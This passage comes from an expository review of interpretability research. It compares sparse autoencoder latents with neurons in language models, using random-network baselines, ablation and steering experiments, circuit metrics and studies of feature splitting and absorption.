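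Bricken and colleagues chose those latents because they were easy to analyse, so they also tested typical ones. After they set aside 460 latents that were never or almost never active, a blinded member of the team scored 412 ranges of activity from 162 latents and neurons. The score reflected how confident the scorer was in an explanation, how consistently the examples fitted it, how specific it was, and whether it also explained the output tokens that the latent or neuron promoted. The team regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the scorer couldn't form a hypothesis. Claude also did significantly better on latents than on neurons when it wrote labels and predicted activity from them.

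Templeton and colleagues made a similar comparison in a much larger model. They sampled 100 random MLP neurons and 100 random latents from their smallest SAE, which had about a million latents. Claude 3 Opus then labelled both and predicted their activity on new text. They report that the latents were significantly more interpretable on average, though they show the scores only in a chart. Claude 3 Opus also rated how well the labels matched the activating text, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match, and the latents again did better. Most latents also didn't closely match any single neuron. In a random sample, 82 per cent had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in any earlier layer.

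These results are good evidence that latents are easier to interpret than neurons. They don't show that the latents are parts of the network, because there may be many ways to divide activations into pieces that are easier to interpret than neurons. Finding out how much of the interpretability comes from training requires a comparison with an untrained network.

### Readable pieces from random networks

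Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer model, which keeps the numbers but destroys their arrangement. An SAE trained on the shuffled model still found many latents for single tokens, such as "file" and "nature". Other latents responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't find sensible interpretations for them. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the text alone would.

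Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a larger experiment with automatic scores on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they trained SAEs on the trained model, on the model before training, and on versions whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same average size and spread. One of these randomized versions kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the start of the network. They used Llama 3.1 70B to label 100 latents from each SAE and to do the fuzzing test.

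In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Random versions of the smallest models scored relatively low, which agrees with what Bricken and colleagues found in their one-layer model. When Heap and colleagues replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with a new random vector every time the token occurred, scores fell almost to chance. High scores therefore seem to depend on each token having a consistent vector, but an untrained network can also produce them.

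A little algebra makes this less surprising. Suppose that a token's vector is a sum of a few feature directions, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and most entries of $z$ are zero. A layer that multiplies $x$ by a matrix $W$, even a random one, gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z.$$

The directions are now the columns of $WD$, but $z$ hasn't changed. The output is still a sum of a few directions, and the same features are present, so an SAE may be able to find them. Real layers also contain nonlinear functions. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found that small random networks with a ReLU seemed to preserve this sparse structure and sometimes increase it. They leave open which effect matters more in the Pythia models.

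Heap and colleagues did, however, find a difference in how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In the random models, latents at every depth tended to respond to one token or a few. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract things. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score isn't enough to show that SAEs learn more from trained models than from random ones, not that SAEs learn nothing more.

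According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers who replied to the paper on Twitter thought that the results were valid but that the automatic labelling method explained part of them. This second-hand account fits the measurements of spread. A latent for one word is easy to describe and predict, so it can score as well as a latent for an abstract idea. Heap and colleagues also mention an earlier study of chess models, in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. A useful chess idea, such as a knight fork, needn't appear as a rare and separate item in the input, so a random network is less likely to pass it along.

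Even a perfectly accurate label for a single-word latent in a random network describes information that no later layer has learned to use.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and made parts of the SAE random. Most of their figures come from a layer near the middle of Gemma-2-2B, an open language model, with 73,728 latents of which about 160 are active at once. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

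- The Frozen Decoder keeps the directions that the latents write at random values. The encoder learns as usual.
- The Soft-Frozen Decoder lets each of those directions move, provided that its cosine with its random starting point stays at 0.8 or above. The encoder again learns freely.
- The Frozen Encoder keeps the directions that the latents look for at random values. It learns only the thresholds for activity and the directions that the latents write.

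Korznikov and colleagues report that these baselines match fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The Soft-Frozen Decoder gives the first and third of the baseline figures, and the Frozen Decoder gives the figure for probing. (The body of the paper has 0.88 for interpretability where the abstract has 0.87.)

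To test interpretability, GPT-4o-mini wrote a label for each latent, then used it to predict which of 100 passages activated the latent. Half of them did. Sparse probing measures how well a simple classifier can recognise a concept, such as positive sentiment, using only the latent that best separates texts with the concept from texts without it. Guessing scores 0.5 in both tests. Causal editing copies some latent values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit changes the model's answer about which country Paris is in to Japan, but leaves its answer about the language spoken in Paris as French. The score is the average of how often the intended change happens and how often everything else stays the same.

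The full results for one type of SAE on this layer look less like a match. Explained variance measures how well the SAE rebuilds the activations, where 1 is a perfect copy and 0 is no better than always returning the average.

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
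| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline comes close to the fully trained SAEs on every measure. Korznikov and colleagues also ran significance tests across three layers, two in Gemma and one in Llama-3-8B, with three runs of each SAE. The fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing, 20 of 30 on editing, and all 30 on explained variance, though many of the gaps are small.

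The scores are close partly because the tests are weak. An edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5 on causal editing, because it fails to make the intended change but leaves everything else alone. In the Llama layer, one fully trained SAE scored 0.53, while a frozen version that completely failed to rebuild the activations (its explained variance was zero) scored 0.49. The test can barely distinguish a working SAE from a useless one in that layer. Korznikov and colleagues themselves point out a different weakness in probing. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will track a given concept by chance, so the score reflects the best latent for the concept and gives little information about a typical one.

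The interpretability score matters most for labels, and it depends on which part of the SAE was random. A label describes when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, and the Soft-Frozen Decoder has a fully trained encoder. Its score of 0.87 is evidence that latents can have readable patterns of activity even when the directions they write are constrained. The Frozen Encoder fixes the input direction each latent responds to, and only about 30 per cent of its latents scored above 0.7, a large drop from an average of 0.90. That is still a surprising number of readable latents to get from random directions and learned thresholds.

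The Soft-Frozen Decoder isn't purely random either. Let $r$ be a latent's random starting direction and $u$ any direction at right angles to it, both of length one. The latent can move to

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u,$$

which also has length one, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Its cosine with $r$ is 0.8, so it obeys the limit, and its cosine with $u$ is 0.6. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, like the layer in Gemma, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with any given feature. The permitted movement can raise that to roughly 0.6. Several latents can also lean the same way while their random parts partly cancel. If four latents with unrelated starting points all lean towards $u$ as far as they can, their sum has a cosine of about 0.83 with it.

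Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any of the random starting points lies within reach of a given feature is less than one in $10^{315}$. This rules out a latent that points exactly along the feature, but latents can still point partly towards it.

Their follow-up suggests that the leaning matters for some tests. They raised the minimum cosine from 0.8 to 0.9 and then to 0.95, which lowers the largest possible lean from 0.6 to 0.44 and then to 0.31. The causal editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.71 and then to 0.68, and it was 0.56 when the same kind of random start was not allowed to move. Much of the editing performance therefore seems to come from the part of each direction that the SAE learned. Probing scores hardly changed across the same four settings, at 0.66, 0.64, 0.64 and 0.67. They didn't report interpretability at the tighter limits, so it is unclear how much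 it depends on the leaning.

The challenge is still serious for anyone who treats a high interpretability score as proof that an SAE has found the network's own features. An SAE whose directions are all kept near random values can score within a few hundredths of an ordinary one. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs, and suggest that anyone proposing a new SAE train the same three baselines alongside it. They also find that most types of SAE miss nearly all the true features in artificial data.

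### From a label to a role

For many latents, the labels support the weakest claim, at least where the latents are strongly active. But even a good label usually doesn't fully describe when a latent is active. The Arabic latent that Bricken and colleagues studied is inactive on the prefix "al-", the equivalent of "the", where a different latent is active. "Arabic script" fairly describes what the first latent responds to, but nobody could predict from that label where the other latent would be active instead. Templeton and colleagues found such gaps hard to measure because it is difficult to generate an unbiased sample of texts about a concept.

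If a label captured everything about a latent's activity, one could predict that activity from the label and substitute the predictions for the real values in the model, which should then work about as well as before. Paulo and Belrose mention that they tried this in earlier work, with mostly negative results. Either the labels or the predictions made from them lose a lot of information that the model needs.

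Bricken and colleagues also tested whether labels help to predict a latent's effects on the output. They gave Claude the labels it had written from the activating texts and asked which output tokens each latent or neuron makes more likely. Claude was right 74 per cent of the time for latents and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. An SAE learns only from activations, not from the weights that come after them, so nothing in its training forces a latent's effects to agree with its label. This is probably the best evidence about roles that labels alone have provided. However, the model had only one layer, so its latents act almost directly on the output. In a deeper model, a latent's effects pass through many further layers and can't be traced from the texts that activate it.

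## Evidence from switching pieces off and changing them

Researchers can guess what a piece of a deep model does, whether it is a neuron, a latent or a subcomponent of the weights, from the texts that activate it. To test the guess, they have to change the piece while the model is running and see what happens to the output. If the output changes as they predicted, that supports the stronger claim that each learned piece has a predictable influence on behaviour.

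### Ablation, steering and attribution

Ablating a piece means switching it off. The simplest way is to set its activity to zero, but if a neuron is usually active, zero can be so unusual that the value itself disrupts the model. Researchers therefore often use mean ablation, which sets the piece's activity to its average over a collection of texts. Steering sets the activity to some other value, often a very high one, or multiplies it by a constant.

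Ablating every piece in turn takes a separate run of the model for each. Attribution is a shortcut that estimates all the effects together. Let $m$ measure the behaviour of interest, for example how far the model's score for the next word "are" exceeds its score for "is". (These scores are called logits, and the model turns them into probabilities.) The attribution of a piece with activity $v$ is

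$$(v - v')\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v},$$

where $v'$ is a reference value such as zero, and the slope $\partial m/\partial v$ is the change in $m$ for each small unit of change in $v$. One backward pass, the same calculation that training uses, gives the slopes for all the pieces.

The estimate is exact when $m$ depends on the pieces linearly, but it can fail badly otherwise. Suppose two neurons, $a$ and $b$, each have the value 1 when the subject of a sentence is plural, and

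$$m = 1 + 4\min(1,\ a+b).$$

Either neuron alone is enough to raise $m$ from 1 to 5, and activating the other adds nothing. When both are active, a small change in either has no effect on $m$, so the slopes and attributions are zero for both. Ablating only one neuron also leaves $m$ at 5. Both tests suggest that neither neuron matters, yet ablating both together lowers $m$ to 1.

The integrated gradients method deals with this by averaging the slope over several points between the reference values and the real ones. If $a$ and $b$ rise together from 0 to 1, the slope for each is 4 over the first half and 0 over the second. Each neuron therefore gets an attribution of 2, the average, and together they account for the whole rise of 4.

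### Steering with SAE latents

Templeton and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet with latents they had already labelled from the inputs that activate them. When they held a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its highest normal activity, the model described itself as the bridge. Holding a latent for transport infrastructure at five times its maximum made the model mention a bridge where it otherwise wouldn't have. Neither latent was active on the original prompts, so the labels predicted effects in situations that hadn't been used to write them.

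Setting the latent for errors in code to three times its maximum made the model produce an error message for a correct program. Setting it to a large negative value made the model ignore a real bug and give the output that the program would have had without the bug. After a small change to the prompt, the model also rewrote the code with the bug removed, although this depended on the exact wording.

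Another latent is active on the names of functions that add numbers, including one that adds only by calling another function, but not on the name of a function that multiplies. Templeton and colleagues gave the model a program that multiplies 1 by 2 and raised this latent's activation to five times its maximum. The model output 3, with the explanation that the function returns the sum of its inputs.

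The effects of these latents closely match what activates them, which is the stronger of the claims about roles. However, Templeton and colleagues picked the bridge latents because they were easy to interpret, and a few striking cases can't show how often a typical latent behaves this way. The experiments also set latents to values far outside their normal range. Setting a latent for hatred and slurs to twenty times its maximum produced racist rants, but Templeton and colleagues point out that this doesn't mean the model would write them when operating normally.

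Successful steering also does not show that the network itself uses the piece as a unit. Steering along a direction halfway between two real features produces the effects of both, and Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs did about as well as ordinary ones at causal editing.

Ablation gives more direct evidence of what a model does in ordinary use, because it removes activity that is already there. Templeton and colleagues asked a model for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and measured how much more likely it was to answer Sacramento than Albany. The five latents whose ablation changed this measure most represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When they asked instead for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, ablating the latents for Bryant and the Lakers still affected the answer, but ablating those for California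 and Los Angeles had little effect.

Looking only at the most active latents would have missed these. Across the prompt about the capital, the Lakers latent ranked 70th by activity and the California latent 97th. The ten latents whose ablation mattered most included eight of the ten ranked highest by attribution, but only three of the ten most active. Attribution and ablation effects had a correlation of 0.8 in these case studies.

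Templeton and colleagues call the Bryant prompt "somewhat cherry-picked". With some other prompts, the important latents mostly represented the input or the upcoming output and showed no intermediate steps. They suspect that in those cases most of the computation happens before or after the one layer they examined.

### Measuring a circuit

A circuit is a small set of pieces, with their connections, that researchers say produces one behaviour. To test a circuit $C$, they ablate everything outside it and see how much of the behaviour survives. Then they do the reverse, ablating the circuit and leaving the rest alone. Write $m(M)$ for the average measurement in the full model, $m(\varnothing)$ for the measurement with all the pieces ablated, $m(C)$ for the measurement when only the circuit is intact, and $m(\overline{C})$ for the measurement when only the rest is intact. Then

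$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\overline{C})-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. The name "completeness" is confusing because a lower score means a more complete circuit.

In the example with $a$ and $b$, $m$ is 5 in the full model and 1 when both neurons are set to zero. A circuit that contains only $a$ keeps $m$ at 5, so its faithfulness is (5 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 1. But if we ablate $a$ and keep $b$, $m$ is still 5, so the circuit's completeness is also 1, which is the worst result. The circuit is sufficient for the behaviour but leaves out $b$, which does the same job as $a$. A circuit with both neurons has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

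The full set of pieces would also get perfect scores, so circuits should be judged by how small they can be and still do well. Faithfulness in this sense measures whether a circuit reproduces the network's behaviour, not whether it uses the same mechanism.

### Subject and verb with latents and with neurons

Marks and colleagues (2025) built such circuits from SAE latents, called them sparse feature circuits, and tested them on agreement between subjects and verbs. The test uses four sentence templates:

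- "The parents" should lead to "are" and not "is".
- "The athlete that the managers" should lead to "like" and not "likes".
- "The athlete that the managers like" should lead to "does" and not "do".
- "The secretaries near the cars" should lead to "have" and not "has".

Each sentence is paired with a version in which the relevant noun is changed from singular to plural, or the reverse. A model that matched the verb to the first noun would get the second example wrong, and one that matched it to the last noun would get the third wrong.

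In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this test to compare latents with neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model. For each template, they computed attributions from 300 sentence pairs and built circuits from the highest-scoring units. They measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 other pairs, ablating units by setting them to their average values. Circuits of latents could also include the part of the activations that the SAE does not reconstruct.

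Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse than they are, according to Arora and colleagues, because they used the coordinates of an MLP layer's output. Those are not neurons, because the layer's final matrix has already mixed the neurons together. (In Llama each neuron's value is the product of two numbers, one of which has passed through a nonlinear function, but the layer still treats every neuron separately.)

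Circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates with similar scores. A neuron affects the output by adding a multiple of one column of $W_{\text{out}}$, which generally has nonzero entries in nearly every coordinate. So even if only one neuron mattered, a circuit of output coordinates would need to include a large share of the coordinates to pass on that neuron's effect.

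With integrated gradients, SAE latents still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons. Arora and colleagues closed this gap with a different attribution method, relevance patching (RelP), which they and another group developed at the same time. RelP treats each nonlinear function as multiplication by a fixed number, the ratio of its current output to its current input. In the example with $a$ and $b$, the function $\min(1, a+b)$ has an input of 2 and an output of 1, so RelP replaces it with multiplication by ½. The slope for each neuron is then 4 × ½ = 2, and each gets an attribution of 2. Integrated gradients gave the same answer, but RelP needs only a single backward pass.

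RelP also holds attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed. Where the model multiplies two values $u$ and $v$, as each neuron does in Llama, ordinary attribution would count their product twice, since

$$u\,\frac{\partial (uv)}{\partial u} + v\,\frac{\partial (uv)}{\partial v} = 2uv.$$

RelP halves the slopes there, so the attributions still add up to the right total. This changes only how researchers choose the circuit, and the ablation tests use the original model.

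With RelP, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, matching the SAE latents. RelP also slightly improved the circuits of latents from MLP outputs, but not from the residual stream. The neurons also did well when Arora and colleagues chose them using single, unpaired sentences. In two Gemma-2 models, circuits of neurons came close to circuits of latents, and a larger dictionary didn't make the latent circuits noticeably smaller.

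This result is a serious problem for one of the main arguments for SAEs, that neurons are too tangled to give small circuits. At least for subject-verb agreement, researchers can get a small and accurate circuit without training any new pieces. But the result doesn't show that each of the 200 neurons has only one role. A neuron that responds to both plural nouns and Korean text can still work in this circuit, because the test sentences contain no Korean. Mean ablation also hides anything a neuron does equally on all the sentences used to compute the average, because setting the neuron to that average preserves it.

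The same limits apply to circuits of latents on this test. Any advantage they may have must come from how they behave on other text, where labels for latents have generally been more accurate than labels for neurons.

### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also looked for readable steps in a circuit of neurons. They used a task that Lindsey and colleagues had studied with cross-layer transcoders, in which a model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model must get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin without writing down "Texas".

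RelP picked out 257 neurons in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. Arora and colleagues used existing automatic labels to choose 23 of them with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, which the researchers named "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues had found the same categories in a different model, using a different kind of piece.

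The researchers tested each group by multiplying its activity by a number between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in the way the group's name suggests. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capital of another state. Scaling the "state" group left the top answer unchanged.

They also steered a single neuron from the "say a capital" group on 50 questions of the same kind. Turning it down changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of the questions, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". This is good evidence that a single neuron can have an interpretable and fairly consistent effect across related prompts.

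The labels of some other neurons fit their groups less well. One of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group has a label mainly about Houston, and the other responds to various places in Texas. One neuron in the "say Austin" group is labeled as promoting or detecting words ending in "un". Together these neurons may represent Dallas or help produce "Austin" in this prompt, but the group names don't describe their individual roles.

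This looks like what one would expect from distributed representations, where several neurons share a role. However, the six groups depend on manual selection, and 23 neurons are only a small part of the 257. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably full circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need better ways to group them. Finding groups of neurons is similar to finding directions, which is what SAEs are designed to do.

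### Finding a variable known in advance

Researchers can also start with a step they think the model carries out and look for a part of the network that performs it. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, to compare several methods for doing this. They score most of the tests by interchange intervention accuracy, which measures how often the model answers as the proposed algorithm predicts after a swap between runs.

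One of the proposed variables is the carry in addition. The sum 17 + 25 involves a carry, and 30 + 47 doesn't. If a method has found the part that represents the carry, copying that part from the second sum into the first should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. The variables for multiple-choice questions are the position of the right answer and the answer itself, and those for a third task are a city's continent, country and language.

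Mueller and colleagues compared methods that choose different parts of a hidden vector:

- Distributed alignment search learns a set of directions that makes the swaps work as well as possible. It rotates the vector, as in the earlier search for "the first pair match".
- A learned mask selects some of the vector's ordinary coordinates and leaves the rest alone.
- The same kind of mask selects latents from an existing SAE.
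- The simplest method swaps the whole vector.

The accuracies below are percentages for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers. The two multiple-choice variables come from a set of easy science questions.

| Variable | Learned directions | Coordinates | SAE latents | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 88 | 85 | 74 | 68 |
| Position of the answer | 74 | 69 | 55 | 47 |
| Carry | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |
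| Continent | 75 | 68 | 64 | 53 |
| Country | 58 | 53 | 50 | 47 |
| Language | 63 | 58 | 55 | 47 |

SAE latents had a lower average score than ordinary coordinates in every row, and in all 16 comparisons when a second set of multiple-choice questions and the model Gemma-2 2B are included, though sometimes by only one point. The scores in the last three rows are weaker than they look, because half the swaps shouldn't change the answer, so an edit that does nothing would score about 50.

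Learned directions have an advantage because distributed alignment search trains them on the variable it has to find. The comparison between coordinates and latents is fairer, since the mask is learned with the same supervision for both. It suggests that the SAEs either didn't isolate these variables in a few latents or lost some of the relevant information. Mueller and colleagues mention AxBench, a steering benchmark in which SAEs also did poorly compared with simple methods.

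Mueller and colleagues use "neuron" for any coordinate of a hidden vector, and most of these vectors came from the residual stream, whose coordinates have no special status, so this result does not favour neurons. A mask can work by selecting many coordinates that together contain most of the information, even if none of them means anything alone. Learned directions also usually did better than coordinates, which is evidence for directions that aren't lined up with the axes.

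The variables are the researchers' guesses, so a low score can mean that the model works differently from what they guessed. No method found the carry in Gemma with an average accuracy above 33 per cent. Mueller and colleagues suggest that Gemma may not have this variable, or may store it nonlinearly.

### Whether different tasks use different pieces

If pieces have distinct roles, ablating the pieces that matter for addition should harm addition more than it harms a science quiz. Li and Subramani (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using five models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, questions about colours, easy science questions, hard science questions, and choosing which of two names completes a sentence.

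For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they ranked the units by attribution and kept the top 10 per cent. The circuit for the task consists of the units that made the list for at least half of the examples. Li and Subramani call circuits consistent if most of the units for one example also belong to the circuit for the whole task. To measure specificity, they set a circuit's units to zero and recorded the loss of accuracy on 200 new examples. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the accuracy that task $A$ loses when they ablate the circuit for task $B$, the specificity gap for task $A$ is

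$$\Delta_A^A - \text{the average of } \Delta_A^B \text{ over the other five tasks } B.$$

A gap of zero means that a task suffers no more from losing its own circuit than from losing another task's.

The results depended heavily on the type of unit. With whole attention heads and MLP layers as units, the circuits were consistent but not specific. In the median case, 89 per cent of an example's circuit belonged to the task's circuit, but the average specificity gap was only 0.7 percentage points. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six tasks shared 17 of these units, 14 of them MLP layers.

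Neurons showed the reverse pattern. The average gap was 29.4 points, but in the median case only 3.9 per cent of an example's circuit was also in the task's circuit. These figures come from a version of integrated gradients. RelP and mean ablation gave the same contrast.

Li and Subramani also tested SAE latents, but only in Gemma-2-2B. The gaps below are percentages of the model's original accuracy on each task.

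| Unit | Share of an example's circuit that recurs | Specificity gap | Average size of a task's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP layers | 91 to 100%, depending on the task | −0.2% | Tens of units |
| Neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% | 2,242 |
| SAE latents | 17.3% | 28.3% | 226 |

Latents were no more specific to a task than neurons. With either kind of unit, ablating the circuit for addition eliminated the model's accuracy at addition. Accuracy on the colour and science questions fell by 55 to 72 per cent when their own circuits were ablated. But ablating another task's circuit still reduced accuracy on these four tasks by 26 to 31 per cent, so the circuits separate the tasks only partly. For the other two tasks, it made no difference whether the ablated circuit was the task's own or another's. This isn't surprising for Boolean logic, where Gemma-2-2B was close to guessing even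 before ablation.

Latents were clearly more consistent than neurons on addition, where 41 per cent of an example's circuit recurred, against 4 per cent for neurons. This gap accounts for most of the difference between their averages. Li and Subramani also checked larger dictionaries, with four times as many latents in each layer, on three tasks. Their latents were about as consistent as those from the smaller dictionaries on two of the tasks and slightly less consistent on addition.

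The circuits of latents were also about ten times smaller, which seems to contradict what Arora and colleagues found. Much of this difference comes from how Li and Subramani set the sizes. Each example's circuit of neurons contained 10 per cent of all 239,616 neurons, or about 24,000. For latents, they took 10 per cent of those with a nonzero attribution on that example, or about 1,100 to 3,100. Still, ablating some 226 latents did as much damage as ablating some 2,242 neurons. But Li and Subramani weren't searching for the smallest circuit of each kind, and ablating a smaller set of well-chosen neurons might have done as much damage.

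Pieces can have roles even when their consistency is low. In the task with two names, Li and Subramani ablated the 256 latents that recurred across examples, and the model still got every answer right. When they ablated the most important latents for each example separately, the probability of the right name fell sharply. They conclude that the shared latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that select the name differ from one example to the next. A latent whose role is narrower than a whole task, such as representing one particular name, should matter for only some examples.

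A harder problem is that different attribution methods select different units. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of units in both divided by the number in either. For the same task, the neurons that integrated gradients and RelP selected had an average overlap of only 0.16. Yet ablating either set reduced accuracy more than ablating an equal number of random neurons did, and the difference was about half of the model's original accuracy. Both sets matter for the task, so passing this test doesn't show that a method has found the only set of neurons that performs it.

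## Evidence from repeating the decomposition

An SAE's weights start out random, so two runs on the same activations begin with different weights. If the latents are parts of the network, both runs should still produce roughly the same ones. Li and Subramani's attribution methods selected mostly different neurons for the same task, but both selected from the network's fixed set of neurons, whereas the set of latents can itself change between runs.

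Bricken and colleagues found that latents learned from different language models resembled one another more than they resembled their own model's neurons. But the latents changed when the researchers made the dictionary larger.

### Splitting and absorption

Base64 is a way of writing any computer file as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64 text in a small dictionary and three in a larger one. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe the three as latents for letters in base64, digits in base64, and base64 that encodes ordinary text characters. This is feature splitting, in which one general latent breaks up into several narrower ones as the dictionary grows.

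All four latents have sensible labels, but it is unclear which of them are parts of the network. The three narrower latents could be fragments of a single base64 unit, or the broad latent could be a blend of three units, in which case ablating it switches off all three. A pluralist could accept both descriptions as levels of detail, like organs and cells, but only if the narrow latents divide up the broad one cleanly.

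The parts often don't have distinct roles, because of feature absorption. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, illustrate this with a latent for words that start with L and another for the word "lion", both of which should be active on "lion". If $\ell$ is the direction for the letter and $n$ is everything else about the word, the sparse autoencoder can reconstruct $\ell + n$ with two latents, one for each term. It can also change the direction of the "lion" latent to $\ell + n$ and leave the L latent off. This gives the same reconstruction with one fewer active latent, so training for sparsity favours it.

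The L latent now responds to words that start with L, except for "lion" and any other words whose own latents have absorbed the letter. Nobody could guess those exceptions from its label. Ablating the L latent leaves the information that "lion" starts with L intact, while ablating the "lion" latent removes it along with the information about the animal. The latent for Arabic script that is inactive on the prefix "al-" may be another example of absorption.

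*A is for Absorption* (2024) measures splitting and absorption in public SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. It detects splitting with a simple classifier that recognises a word's first letter from a limited number of latents. Adding a second latent improves the classifier a lot for L, which indicates a split, but makes little difference for N. Both effects are more common in sparser SAEs. Absorption is also more common in wider ones, so a bigger dictionary is unlikely to prevent it.

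### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find canonical units, meaning a set of units that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They trained eight SAEs, with between 768 and 98,304 latents each, on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They invented a procedure called SAE stitching to find out what the larger SAEs add.

An SAE's output is a sum with one contribution from each latent, so researchers can copy a latent from a large SAE into a small one and measure how the reconstruction error changes. Suppose the activation vector is $2d$, where $d$ has length one, and the small SAE already rebuilds it exactly. A copied latent that also contributes $2d$ brings the total to $4d$, and the squared error rises from 0 to 4. If the small SAE had missed $2d$, the same latent would have reduced the error from 4 to 0. A rise in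 error therefore suggests that the latent repeats what the small SAE already covers, and a fall suggests that it adds something new. Leask and colleagues call latents that raise the error reconstruction latents and those that lower it novel latents.

There are too many combinations to test them all, so as a shortcut, a latent was counted as novel if the direction it writes has a cosine below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary. Adding latents below that threshold tended to reduce the error.

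Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were novel compared with the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and the most similar latents in the smaller SAE have a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. Where this latent is active, the smaller SAE's error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rises only from 2.23 to 2.52. Adding all 657 latents to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10 per cent. The larger SAE's error is about 18 per cent lower, so very roughly half of its advantage comes from information that the smaller SAE lacked.

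The remaining latents in the larger SAE mostly represent information that the smaller SAE already captures. To avoid counting this information twice, Leask and colleagues removed the similar latents from the smaller SAE when they inserted the new ones. These swaps almost always reduced the number of latents active at once, so the larger SAE represents much the same information more sparsely.

Some of the swapped latents closely resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, which splitting would not produce. Leask and colleagues explain this with the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six latents, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, and use only one. If $b$ and $s$ are perpendicular directions of length one for "blue" and "square",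 the combined latent has direction $(b+s)/\sqrt2$. Rebuilding $b+s$ takes either two separate latents at strength 1, with a total activity of 2, or the combined latent at strength $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. The training penalty therefore favours the combined latent, whether it counts active latents or adds up their activity, even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

The combined latent has a cosine of 0.71 with each of its two parts, just above the threshold. A latent that combined three perpendicular parts would have a cosine of 0.58 with each and would count as novel. Some of the 657 may therefore be combinations too.

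### Decomposing the latents

If large dictionaries contain combinations, it should be possible to take them apart. Leask and colleagues trained a "meta-SAE" on the decoder directions of another SAE's latents, rather than on a model's activations. The meta-SAE represented 49,152 directions using a dictionary of 2,304 meta-latents, with about four active for each direction.

The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. The meta-latents for rugby included ones for sports, sports leagues, Ireland and words that begin with R. To check such breakdowns, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly 73 per cent of the time on 1,000 latents, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.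 The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size trained on the model's activations.

This is good evidence that the latents of a large SAE are related in ways that their separate labels don't show. It is weaker evidence that the smaller pieces are the real ones, because the meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, and because two directions can share a component for reasons unrelated to the SAE. Later layers read a direction by taking dot products with it, so they can treat Einstein partly like other scientists only if his direction overlaps with theirs. The overlap would be needed even if the network identified Einstein in a single step.

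Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They conclude that no single dictionary size will produce them, and advise researchers to try several sizes and keep whichever suits the task.

### The same data with a different seed

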